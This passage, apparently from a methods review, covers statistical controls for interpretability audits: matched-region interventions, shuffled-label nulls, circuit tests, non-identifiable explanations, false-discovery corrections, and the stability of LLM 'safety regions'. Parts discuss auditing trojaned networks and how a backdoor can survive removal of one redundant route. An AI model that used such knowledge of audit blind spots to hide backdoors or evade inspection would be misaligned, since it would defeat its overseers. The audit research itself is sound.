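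Rates are harder to estimate from natural flaws. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly uncovered unexpected failures in accurate models, but Casper and colleagues complain that such tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. Both can be true because a list of discoveries omits the flaws that audits missed and the reports that turned out to be wrong.

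A clean network lacks the planted flaw, but it may have natural ones. If an explanation method correctly reports one of these, the study will count that report as a false alarm. Natural flaws cause a different problem for Denain and Steinhardt's score. The reproducibility study notes that misleading correlations are common in popular datasets and often appear in both the training and test images. Twelve networks trained on the same photographs will probably learn many of the same shortcuts, so a suspect network with those shortcuts would look normal.

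Leaving out clean models is a more serious gap. Casper and colleagues' benchmark uses only networks with trojans, and the right answer is always among the eight options. It can measure how often people find a trigger, but not how often they would report one in a network that has none. The 12.5% baseline is also correct only if participants without any information would choose all eight options equally often, and some pictures or words may be more attractive than others. Running the same tools on a clean copy of the network, with the same options plus "none of these", would measure both false alarms and the true baseline.

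## Intervening on the claimed region and on matched regions

An auditor who has a single model and no clean copy of it cannot count false alarms on clean models. The comparison then has to come from inside the model. The auditor changes the claimed region, records the effect on behaviour, changes a matched region by the same amount, and records that effect too. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, writes the result as a difference:

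specificity = Δ(claimed region) − Δ(matched region)

where Δ is the change in the behaviour that the claim is about. The null hypothesis is that the two effects are equal. The effect of the matched change is rarely zero, since even random changes to a language model's internal activity can alter its safety behaviour, as *The Rogue Scalpel* reports. One matched region also gives little idea of how much such effects vary. With many of them, the auditor can compute a p-value using the same formula as for random networks.

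### What has to match

| Property | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|
| Size | Changing more pixels, neurons or features usually does more harm |
| Activity | Removing a feature that is often or strongly active takes more away from the model |
| Norm (length) of the change | A larger change tends to move the output further, whatever its direction |
| Layer and position | Some places in the network affect the output more directly than others |
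| General damage | A model that no longer works properly fails at everything, including the behaviour in question |

Suppose that removing any feature raises a model's error in proportion to the activity removed, regardless of what the feature represents. The claimed feature is active on 20% of words with an average strength of 5, and a randomly chosen control feature is active on 2% of words with a strength of 1. Removing the claimed feature then raises the error 50 times as much as removing the control (0.2 × 5 = 1, against 0.02 × 1 = 0.02). This difference comes only from frequency and strength, but an analyst could mistake it for evidence that the claimed feature is important. Removing a control with the same frequency and strength would raise the error by the same amount as removing the claimed feature.

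Using the same settings for both regions does not guarantee changes of the same size. Researchers often scale every direction to length 1, then replace the model's activity along it with the value from another prompt. The size of that change is

|⟨h′ − h, v⟩|

where h and h′ are the activity on the two prompts, v is the direction and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Two directions of equal length can give very different values. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, Eftekharizadeh found an effect that beat both of its controls in every run and passed all the criteria fixed in advance. But the change along the claimed direction was about three times as large as the change for one control and twelve times as large as for the other, which could explain the result on its own.

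General damage can even make a control score higher than the genuine effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested whether a proposed map between two language models was correct. It changed the activity of the first model, used the map to transfer the change to the second, and checked whether both models' outputs shifted in the same way. An early version of the test overwrote the activity at every position in the text, which pushed both models towards the same common words. A control built from random words scored 0.70, while the genuine map scored 0.39. After the study switched to a small change at one position, the weakest genuine map scored 0.67 and the best control scored 0.23.

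A matched region must also lack the cue being tested. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most parts of the X-ray, so painting over the tag might have the same small effect as painting over an equal patch of shoulder, even though the network depends on hospital cues.

### Three acceptance rates

Passing one test often leads researchers to accept a claim that needs another. *Null Controls* separates a descriptive test, which decides whether to accept a candidate explanation, from a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the explanation is right. It then reports three rates:

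- The null acceptance rate is the share of known empty candidates that the descriptive test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the known empty ones, that also pass the consequence test.

The first two are the false alarm rate and the sensitivity of the descriptive test. An example from physics shows that a reasonable-looking test can have a very high false alarm rate. The test checked whether a simplified description of a physical system could predict its own future values. A description that sets every quantity to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on all 129 when the test also required it to preserve measurable properties of the original system.

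For sparse autoencoder features, the descriptive test was the word-frequency test described earlier. It rejected all 16 empty features, so its null acceptance rate was zero. By the study's own account, this is weak evidence, because the features' rates were at most 1.2 times the usual rate, far below the threshold of four times. Four of the 16 were real features with noise added, and their originals had scored between 137 and 187.

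The consequence test was the removal test, which gives each feature a specificity score:

S = (ΔL_word − ΔL_other) / SE

Here ΔL_word is the rise in the model's prediction loss at places where the labelled word comes next, ΔL_other is the rise everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_word was positive. Subtracting ΔL_other corrects for general damage, since a change that harms all predictions equally scores zero.

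The study also matched each labelled feature with three others from the same layer, by how often and how strongly they were active, and tested these matches on the labelled feature's word. It therefore compared the labelled word with other words, and the labelled feature with its matches.

The consequence agreement rate reported earlier was 0.45, compared with 0.005 for the matched features. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.29 to 0.58. The matched rate is slightly too low because a set of three matched features counted as passing only if most of them passed. Using only the first match gives 0.02, which hardly changes the conclusion.

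The 0.45 pass rate depends more on which features are counted. Of the 600 features selected, 191 had labels too rare in the test text to judge, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 0.31. Of those 191, 118 shared one label, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. The features tested were also the most strongly labelled of the 605 to 1,453 in each setting that passed the frequency test. The pass rate was 0.55 among the top ten and 0.45 among the top 150, so it may be lower among the rest.

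The study fixed its main comparison before the first run with matched features, which gave 0.46 against 0.07. Once that result was known, it changed how it defined a label, removed a feature and matched features. Both versions support the same conclusion, but the changes make the exact figures less trustworthy.

A feature can fail the removal test and still have an effect. Switching a feature on where it was normally inactive helped predict the labelled word for 65% of features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. But the switching-on test had no matched features for comparison, so nobody knows how many unrelated features would also have passed it.

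### Why a negative result needs a positive control

A failed removal test counts against a feature's label only if the test can detect real effects. The positive controls in *Null Controls* were the directions in the model's activity that most directly raise its score for each labelled word. The share that the test detected varied enormously between settings:

| Setting | Labelled features that passed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the opposite effect |
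|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

In the first setting, the test found every positive control, so the 46% of features that failed probably lack the specific effect. In the second, it missed about a fifth of the controls. If the features' effects were as easy to detect as the controls', the true share with a specific effect would be about 0.24/0.79, or 30%, instead of 24%. The share would be higher still if real features have weaker effects than the controls, which may be the case because the control directions were chosen to be strong.

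The last row is harder to interpret because the positive controls seem to have failed. Removing them usually harmed other predictions more than those of the labelled word, so the detection rate of 0.07 is not a reliable estimate of how many effects the test detects. The test clearly detects some effects in this setting, since 42% of real features passed it, compared with 2% of matched ones. The other 58% of real features may have failed because the test missed their effects, so their failure is only weak evidence against their labels.

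If removing a suspected backdoor region changes nothing, the auditor should plant a similar backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether the same procedure can detect it.

### A geometry-matched null and a shuffled-label null

Random directions are a common control for a claim about an internal direction, but they may be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh found an example while studying how language models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that one of the wrong options was correct. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 63.8 percentage points, but the model's explanations mentioned the expert only 0.43% of the time. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the model still used information about the expert's choice when it wrote the explanation.

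To find a direction for the expert's choice, Eftekharizadeh recorded the model's activity on each question twice, with the expert naming a different wrong option each time, and took the difference between the two recordings. Eftekharizadeh then used these differences to estimate an average effect for each option, and defined the direction for a pair of options as the difference between their effects. These directions predicted the differences for new questions with an R² of 0.955.

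The study next erased the activity along the direction at the point in the text where the model gives its answer. It then measured how far this moved the probabilities for the first word of the explanation towards their values when the expert names the other option. On this scale, 1 is the shift caused by changing the expert's choice. The effect was 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which is tiny but clearly above zero.

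Two nulls gave opposite verdicts on it:

- The geometry-matched null used random directions drawn with the same covariance as the model's activity, so they tended to point where the activity varies most. The real direction had a larger effect than these in all three runs.
- The shuffled-label null kept the recorded differences but scrambled which options they belonged to, then fitted new directions in the same way. These reproduced 61 to 76% of the real effect. The rule fixed in advance required the upper end of the 95% interval for this share to be below 50%.

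Shuffled and random directions give different results because they preserve different properties of the fitted direction. The fitting procedure makes every direction a weighted sum of the recorded differences, and shuffling changes only the weights, so a shuffled direction is still made of activity that changes when the expert's choice changes. A random direction with the right covariance mostly follows variation between questions, much of which has nothing to do with the expert. If the fitted direction outperforms the random ones, this suggests that it picks up something relevant to the expert's sentence, but does not show that the effect depends on which option the expert named.

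The size of the change does not explain why the claim failed, because changes along the shuffled directions were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those along the real one. But the shuffled null may be slightly too strict, because directions made from the same differences will overlap by chance, and shuffling alters which pairs of options the data connect. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the study has not established the effect, and leaves open whether the model uses the information in some other way.

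Copying activity between runs raises the same problem. In another model, Qwen3-1.7B, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the output by 0.194. Activity from a run where the expert named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so the first shift does not by itself show that the explanation draws on the original decision. Much of the shift came from copying activity into the wrong positions in the text. After this was corrected, the part that depended on the expert's choice was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

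A direction fitted to honest and deceptive prompts needs the same check. Researchers can shuffle the labels, refit the direction, apply a change of the same size along the new direction, and see how much of the effect remains.

### Tests for whole circuits

A claimed region can also be a circuit, a small subnetwork that supposedly carries out one task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) presents statistical tests for such claims. To run a circuit alone, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replace the signals on every connection outside it, often with signals from a slightly altered prompt. For a model that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the altered prompt might change only 1973 to 1901, so the completion no longer needs to be a year after 73.

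Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The null hypothesis is |Pr(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε, where ε is a small tolerance.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
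- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter.

The minimality test uses randomly added connections as a matched control. Nobody knows in advance which connections are unnecessary, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added connections and measure how much performance changes. Repeating this shows how large a change to expect from removing an irrelevant connection. If removing one of the circuit's own connections changes performance no more than that, the connection is probably unnecessary.

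They tested six published circuits. Two had been built into models by hand, so the right answer was known, and both fitted the ideal. None of the four found in trained language models passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, failed only equivalence. The circuit that completes code documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for identifying indirect objects and the one for comparing years failed all three. They could remove 20% of the connections in two of the circuits with little effect.

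Still, Shi and colleagues found that these circuits were far from random subnetworks. Their more lenient test measures how often the circuit matches the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and researchers can make the test harder by choosing stronger random circuits. A circuit can therefore contain much of the relevant mechanism and still be a poor guide to what removing it will do.

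In the equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, so a circuit passes when the data don't show a violation. With too few examples, even a bad circuit would pass. The tests can detect violations, since the other circuits failed them, but a pass still requires checking that the test had enough data.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests an explanation as a whole. If the explanation implies that a component doesn't matter, the method replaces its activity with activity from another input chosen at random. If it implies that the component matters only because it tracks some property, such as whether a bracket is open, the replacement comes from an input with the same property. The method makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The replacements come from real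 inputs, so they have a typical size and variation, whereas setting activity to zero may put the model in a state it never normally enters.

A simple account of induction in a two-layer language model preserved only 35% of performance on this test. After Redwood Research revised the account to let information flow through additional routes, it preserved 86%. The test can miss errors because it cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that leaves out a component that only makes the model worse on the tested examples.

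### Several explanations that all pass

Two contradictory explanations can both pass strict intervention tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Many different circuits within the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The team also worked in the other direction, proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in more than one way, for example as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The team tried only two candidate algorithms, and each fitted in several places and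 got a perfect score on the swap test described earlier for alignment search.

Explanations often differ without conflicting because they answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues exclude these cases by fixing the behaviour to be explained and the kind of simplification allowed. They then count two explanations as incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if the algorithm is the same but assigned to different parts of the network.

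*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. The first is underspecification, where several explanations fit the same observations, as when many different probes predict a label equally well. It mainly affects methods that only predict, such as attribution maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by restricting the explanations they allow. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, and researchers can reduce it by asking more varied questions about the effects of interventions.

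The paper defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set E of admissible explanations, and an error measure D. The risk L(e) of an explanation e in E is its average error over questions drawn from μ. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. If several explanations tie for the lowest risk, the same method may return a different one when run on a different sample.

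The paper's smallest example has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, both copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B

so Y always equals X. The admissible explanations are "A alone", "B alone", "both" and "neither". To test one, researchers set every part outside it to 0. "A alone" then predicts Y = X, which is correct, and so do "B alone" and "both". These three have zero risk if the only question is how the output depends on the input. "Neither" always predicts 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1.

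Choosing the smallest explanation leaves "A alone" and "B alone" tied. No preference for simplicity can separate them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Interventions on the individual parts do break the tie:

| Intervention | True output | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "Both" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
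| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

If X is 1 half the time and all five questions count equally, "A alone" and "B alone" each have a risk of 0.2, while "both" has a risk of 0. Adding questions can shrink the set of explanations that answer every question correctly, but never enlarge it. The questions to add are obvious in this network, but in a large one, a second route may become active only in certain contexts, so nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal it.

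The example also shows how a matched control can mislead. Removing A has no effect, and neither does removing an irrelevant part of the same size, so the comparison suggests that A does nothing. Only removing both A and B shows that they matter. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suspected something similar when they removed an attention head that attended mainly to corner text and an X-ray classifier's diagnoses barely changed.

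### Realist and pragmatic replies

A realist holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not current tests can find it. On this view, ties reflect weak tests, and the example with A and B supports this because better questions lead to a unique answer. *The Dead Salmons* doesn't reject the position but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters even more to a realist than to others. Méloux and colleagues' results show how hard it is to get such evidence. Their networks were so small that they could test every candidate, but several incompatible algorithms still passed a strict causal test. Many incompatible circuits also remained when they required circuits to be both accurate and minimal.

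The pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, but also discuss stricter criteria for people who think real understanding requires a single answer. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, went further in a later comment on the post. Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. *The Dead Salmons* shares the pragmatic aim, but warns that a test of usefulness also needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty, because a useless method can score well by luck.

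For vulnerabilities, the pragmatic view works only if researchers say what they will use the explanation for. Suppose Y in the example is a backdoor and X is its trigger. The explanation "A alone" predicts perfectly when the backdoor will activate, which is enough for an alarm. It also wrongly predicts that removing A will disable the backdoor, which would still work through B.

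## Searching many candidates and repeating the search

Researchers often find a claimed region by scoring thousands of features, neurons or image patches and keeping the best. This search returns a best candidate even for a model with no vulnerability, so researchers need to know how well the best candidate would score if there were nothing to find.

### Ten thousand candidates with nothing to find

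Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 autoencoder features for a link with deceptive answers, and none is linked. At a threshold of 0.05, about 500 features will pass by chance. The lowest p-value will typically be around 0.0001, which would be strong evidence if the auditor had tested only that feature.

The list isn't much more trustworthy when some of the effects are real. If 100 of the 10,000 features do have a link and the test detects 80 of them, the other 9,900 still contribute about 495 false positives, so 86% of the 575 reported features are wrong. Even a search of eight tests at 0.05 has a 34% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁸), as Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*.

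Selection also exaggerates effects. The top candidate's score is usually high partly by chance, so it tends to fall on new data. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Separate data and stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is to search in one part of the data and test in another. The auditor could pick the 20 strongest features using half of the prompts, then test only those 20 on the other half. If none has a real link, about one will pass at 0.05, and the second half gives an estimate of each effect free of the winner's curse. Splitting the data leaves less for each step. The halves must also be independent. If passages from a single article, like the one behind the "Townsend" label, appear in both halves, a coincidence in that article will appear in both too.

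Researchers can also keep all the data and make the threshold stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005 for 10,000 features. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. However, it misses many real effects, and a test based on random draws needs a very large number of draws to reach this threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

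p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, plus five above 0.1. Without correction, five pass at 0.05. Bonferroni keeps the two below 0.005. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the sorted p-values with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on, and keeps the first four because the fourth is the last one at or below its threshold.

With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, the procedure should report vulnerabilities in at most 5% of searches of a model that has none, because every discovery in such a model is false. This holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related tests. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated searches, so more than 5% of the discoveries in a particular list can be false.

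### Explanations as hypothesis tests

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020; first released in 2019) builds this correction into an explanation method. For each candidate region of an input, the method draws replacement content from a generative model conditioned only on the surroundings. It runs the classifier on each altered input, computes a p-value for the region with the same formula as for random networks, and then applies Benjamini-Hochberg across the regions.

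Drawing thousands of replacements is slow, so they also offer a version that needs only one per region. It records the difference z between the original output and the new one. If a region is unimportant, z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. The method chooses the smallest cut-off c for which

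(1 + number of z ≤ −c) / (number of z ≥ c) ≤ α

With 40 differences above the cut-off and 3 below its negative, the estimated rate is 4/40, or 10%.

In one photograph of two impalas, LIME highlighted only the animal on the left. Replacing that animal lowered the network's probability for "impala" by 0.006, while replacing the one on the right, which the new method had selected, lowered it by 0.597.

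On artificial data, the rate of false discoveries stayed below the 0.2 target in all but one setting, where the one-replacement version reached 0.212. A low error rate can also mean that a method reports very little. For a model with sharp thresholds and correlated inputs, the version with repeated draws made no false discoveries but also found none of the important features.

The correction also cannot fix an error caused by a bad replacement. In a photograph of an airship, the generator filled a patch of plain sky with something unrealistic, the probability of "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811, and the method reported the sky as important. Drawing more replacements from the same generator could make this mistake look more certain.

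In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a related technique to autoencoder features from a small language model. The technique creates a knockoff of each feature, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels, which here mark film reviews as positive or negative. A classifier then predicts the labels from the features and knockoffs together, and a feature counts as a discovery if it gets sufficiently more weight than its knockoff. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features and kept 129 at a false discovery rate of 10%.

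Controlling false discoveries does not limit how many real ones are missed, so Enkhbayar's inference that the other 75% are noise does not follow. The guarantee on false discoveries is also only approximate here, because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but one of the highest-ranked features was active on just 5% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest.

### Subsets of data where a model fails

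A claimed region can also be a subset of the data. Slice Finder, a tool by Chung and colleagues, searches for groups, such as "married people", on which a model makes unusually large errors. It starts with groups defined by one property and adds properties to those that do not qualify.

A group has to pass two tests. Welch's t-test checks whether the average loss is higher inside the group than outside, and allows for unequal sizes and variances. The second test requires a minimum effect size:

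φ = √2 × (L_in − L_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)

where L is the average loss and σ² its variance. This expresses the difference in standard deviations. It is needed because a trivial difference becomes significant in a large enough dataset. For a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, the tool's top five groups ranged from 14,065 married people, with an effect size of 0.58, to 67 people with one particular capital gain, with an effect size of 0.94.

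Slice Finder's users can stop the search or change its settings at any time, so nobody knows the number of tests in advance. The tool therefore uses alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. In theory, the expected number of false discoveries is then at most α times the expected number of discoveries.

But the tool uses its budget only to test groups that have already reached the minimum effect size on the same data. Chung and colleagues often set this minimum at 0.4. If losses are roughly normal and equally variable, a harmless group of 67 people reaches 0.4 by chance about once in 2,000 tries. A group of that size that reaches 0.4 has a t-value of at least about 3.3 (0.4 × √67), so it will almost certainly pass the significance test too. A search through many thousands of groups would let several harmless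 ones through, although only a few tests would count against the budget. Groups that Slice Finder reports therefore need a second test on new data. Enkhbayar's preselection avoids this problem because it chose features by how active they were, without using the labels.

### Testing a region that the network picked

Splitting the data is impossible when the finding concerns a single image. An alternative is selective inference, which calculates the p-value only among cases where the search would have made the same selection.

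Suppose a method highlights any pixel with a value above 2, and pixels of pure noise follow a standard normal distribution. For a highlighted pixel with the value 2.1, an ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.018, which is misleadingly low because the test doesn't account for how the pixel was selected. Among noise pixels above 2, 79% are also above 2.1, so the selective p-value, which does account for the selection, is 0.79. A highlighted pixel with the value 4 would still be convincing, with a selective p-value of 0.0014.

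*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) does this for heat maps. Its test compares the highlighted region of a brain scan with the same region in a scan from a healthy person. One version uses the difference in average brightness between the two regions. It varies this difference while holding everything else in the two scans fixed, and finds all the values for which the network would highlight the same region. It can find these values exactly for networks built from piecewise linear operations. The p-value is the probability, among those values only, of a difference at least as large as the observed one.

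In a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value for the highlighted region was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. On images of pure noise, the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, but the ordinary test did not. The Bonferroni correction also controlled false positives but detected the fewest real signals, because it corrects for every region the network might have highlighted, and even a 256-pixel image has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions.

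Miwa and colleagues' p-value measures whether the image contains something unusual in the highlighted region. They present it as a measure of how reliable the region is, but it doesn't measure whether the network relies on what is there. For example, a hospital tag is bright and absent from an untagged reference scan. If a heat map highlighted the tag, this test would probably return a tiny p-value even for a network that ignores tags when making its diagnosis.

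### Neurons that almost all pass

False discovery control is of little use if the null hypothesis is false for nearly every candidate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, searched language models for "safety neurons", which respond to harmful requests. They used 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless ones and 200 questions from a general knowledge test, and selected neurons in four steps:

1. Keep neurons that are more active on average for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.
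2. Apply Welch's t-test to each neuron, with Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 across all layers.
3. Calculate ρ = (μ_u − μ_s)/(μ_h − μ_s), where μ_h, μ_s and μ_u are the average activities for harmful prompts, harmless prompts and knowledge questions. Drop neurons with ρ above 0.5, since they respond strongly to ordinary questions as well.
4. Rank the rest by how well they separate harmful from harmless prompts and keep a fixed number.

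The fourth step removes most of the neurons. Zhao and colleagues observe that almost every neuron differs between the two sets of prompts, so they keep only the top 2,500, or about one in 424 of the 1,060,864 neurons in one model. The false discovery guarantee covers the list after the second step and does not automatically apply to a shorter list chosen from it, although the strongest neurons are less likely to be flukes.

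A more serious limit is that rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that a neuron responds differently to the two sets of prompts. The sets came from separate collections, so the neuron might be responding to their style, length or subject. A neuron that detects the style of one collection would correctly pass the t-test without being a safety neuron. Using harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in wording and subject would help to distinguish safety neurons from these others.

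A feature that truly correlates with a behaviour may still have little effect on it when changed. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, then tested them on 1,755 others. One task was to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd of 39 raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the tests, so it only illustrates what can happen.

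Overall, for features whose removal had some effect, a linear probe fitted to the feature's activity predicted the direction of that effect in only 17 to 35% of cases, while a prediction based on the model's gradient was right in 91 to 97%. The probe may do worse than a coin flip partly because it uses only the last position in the text, so it predicts no change for features that are active only earlier.

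Guo and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind need not help predict the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies across the activity patterns they produce, but an intervention can push the activity in a direction that none of them covers. Two models could then give identical outputs on every prompt but respond in opposite ways to the intervention. Correcting for multiple testing makes it more likely that the association is real, but the effect of changing a feature still needs a separate test with matched features.

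### Ten searches for a safety region

Another check is to repeat the whole search on new data. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* for "safety regions", sets of parameters that supposedly control whether a language model refuses harmful requests. If such a region exists, developers might protect it while training the model for other purposes.

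The study tested four published approaches. One scores individual weights, using either of two formulas called SNIP and Wanda. SafeNeuron looks for neurons that matter consistently across harmful requests, and NLSR selects weights in small add-on matrices that adjust the model. SafeLayer looks for a run of neighbouring layers. For each approach, Li and colleagues used the original dataset of harmful requests and drew nine more of the same size from another collection. They then measured the overlap of the ten resulting regions as the number of parameters in all ten divided by the number in at least one:

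| Method | Share selected | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without generally useful parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 1–9% | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 1–9% | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | varies | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 20% | 0.01, 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.001, 0.08 and 0.09 |

The ranges cover several models and settings, and each of the three NLSR figures is for a different model. Li and colleagues call most of these overlaps low to moderate, since a perfectly stable region would score 1. The overlap expected by chance is also a useful comparison.

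Suppose each of the ten searches picked a random 1% of the parameters. A given parameter would be in all ten sets with probability 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, and in at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The expected overlap is the ratio of the two, about 10⁻¹⁹, and ten such sets from a model with seven billion parameters would almost certainly share none. For random sets of 20%, the expected overlap is about 10⁻⁷, so even NLSR's 0.01 is tens of thousands of times the chance level. The regions therefore overlap far more than random sets would, though they are still far from identical.

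Overlap across ten sets can be low even when the sets share most of their members. SNIP's smallest regions in one model had an overlap of 0.29. A core shared by all ten regions would produce this score if it made up 80% of each region and every other parameter appeared in only one region, since 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.29. If every parameter outside the core appeared in nine of the ten regions, the core would be only about 31% of each region. The ten searches could therefore agree on most of each region or on less than a third of it.

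The comparison with random sets doesn't rule out another null hypothesis, that the methods find parameters important for all requests. Understanding any request takes many of the same parameters, whether or not the request is harmful. Li and colleagues addressed this by running each method on a dataset of ordinary requests and removing the parameters it selected. In the SNIP example, removing the top 2% for ordinary requests lowered the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. This means at least about 46% of the shared core was among those top 2%, compared with 2% by chance. The same calculation for SafeNeuron on that model, where the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16, gives at least 88%. Much of the core shared by the ten searches therefore isn't specific to safety.

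Researchers cannot tell from a single ordinary dataset how much of the overlap between safety regions depends on the prompts being harmful. A better control would run the same search on ten datasets of ordinary requests, with the same sizes and thresholds as for the harmful prompts. If the regions found from ordinary requests overlap with one another and with the safety regions as much as the safety regions overlap among themselves, the harmful content made no difference to the search. Some of the ordinary requests should also sound alarming, such as a question about killing a Python process, so that alarming vocabulary cannot explain a difference. Researchers would still need to change the safety region and an equally important ordinary region by the same amount to see which affects refusals more.

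Repeating a search on near copies of the same data also makes the region it finds look more stable than it is. When Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time for SafeNeuron on one model, the overlap after removing useful parameters seemed to settle, and the last of the nine new datasets lowered it by only 3.3%. But those nine came from the same collection and were almost identical in meaning. When they added the original dataset last instead, the overlap fell by 23.7%.

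They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or violence. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to produce regions that overlapped more (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), which suggests that these methods partly pick up the subject of the requests. The correlations for SafeNeuron were only 0.12 to 0.28.

SafeLayer is missing from the table because Li and colleagues could not reproduce its main result. Its first step, which shows that the middle layers begin to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, gave similar results on all ten datasets. The second step finds the exact layers by strengthening or weakening them and counting how many harmless requests the model then refuses. The code for counting refusals was not available, so the team used keywords and a GPT-4 judge, but neither reproduced the published results. The judge agreed closely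 with a human on 100 answers per model, so judging errors probably don't explain the failure. The layers chosen from the refusal counts also differed across three sets of requests.

Li and colleagues stress that these results concern consistency and do not refute earlier evidence that changing the regions affects safety. A model may have several sets of parameters that can each support refusals, like the two interchangeable parts A and B, and searches on different data could find different sets.

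### Searches that go unreported

Corrections for search work only if researchers know and report how much they searched. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that used explanation methods in genomics. A language model extracted details from each paper. A team member checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time.

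Of these papers, 86% used a single explanation method. Nearly half judged the explanations by looking at them, and only 2.81% tested them in laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, typically without mentioning how many others the researchers had examined or whether any had failed. The survey can't show how much searching took place, and some of these researchers may have looked at only three cases. But readers can't tell whether three reported successes came from three cases or three hundred.

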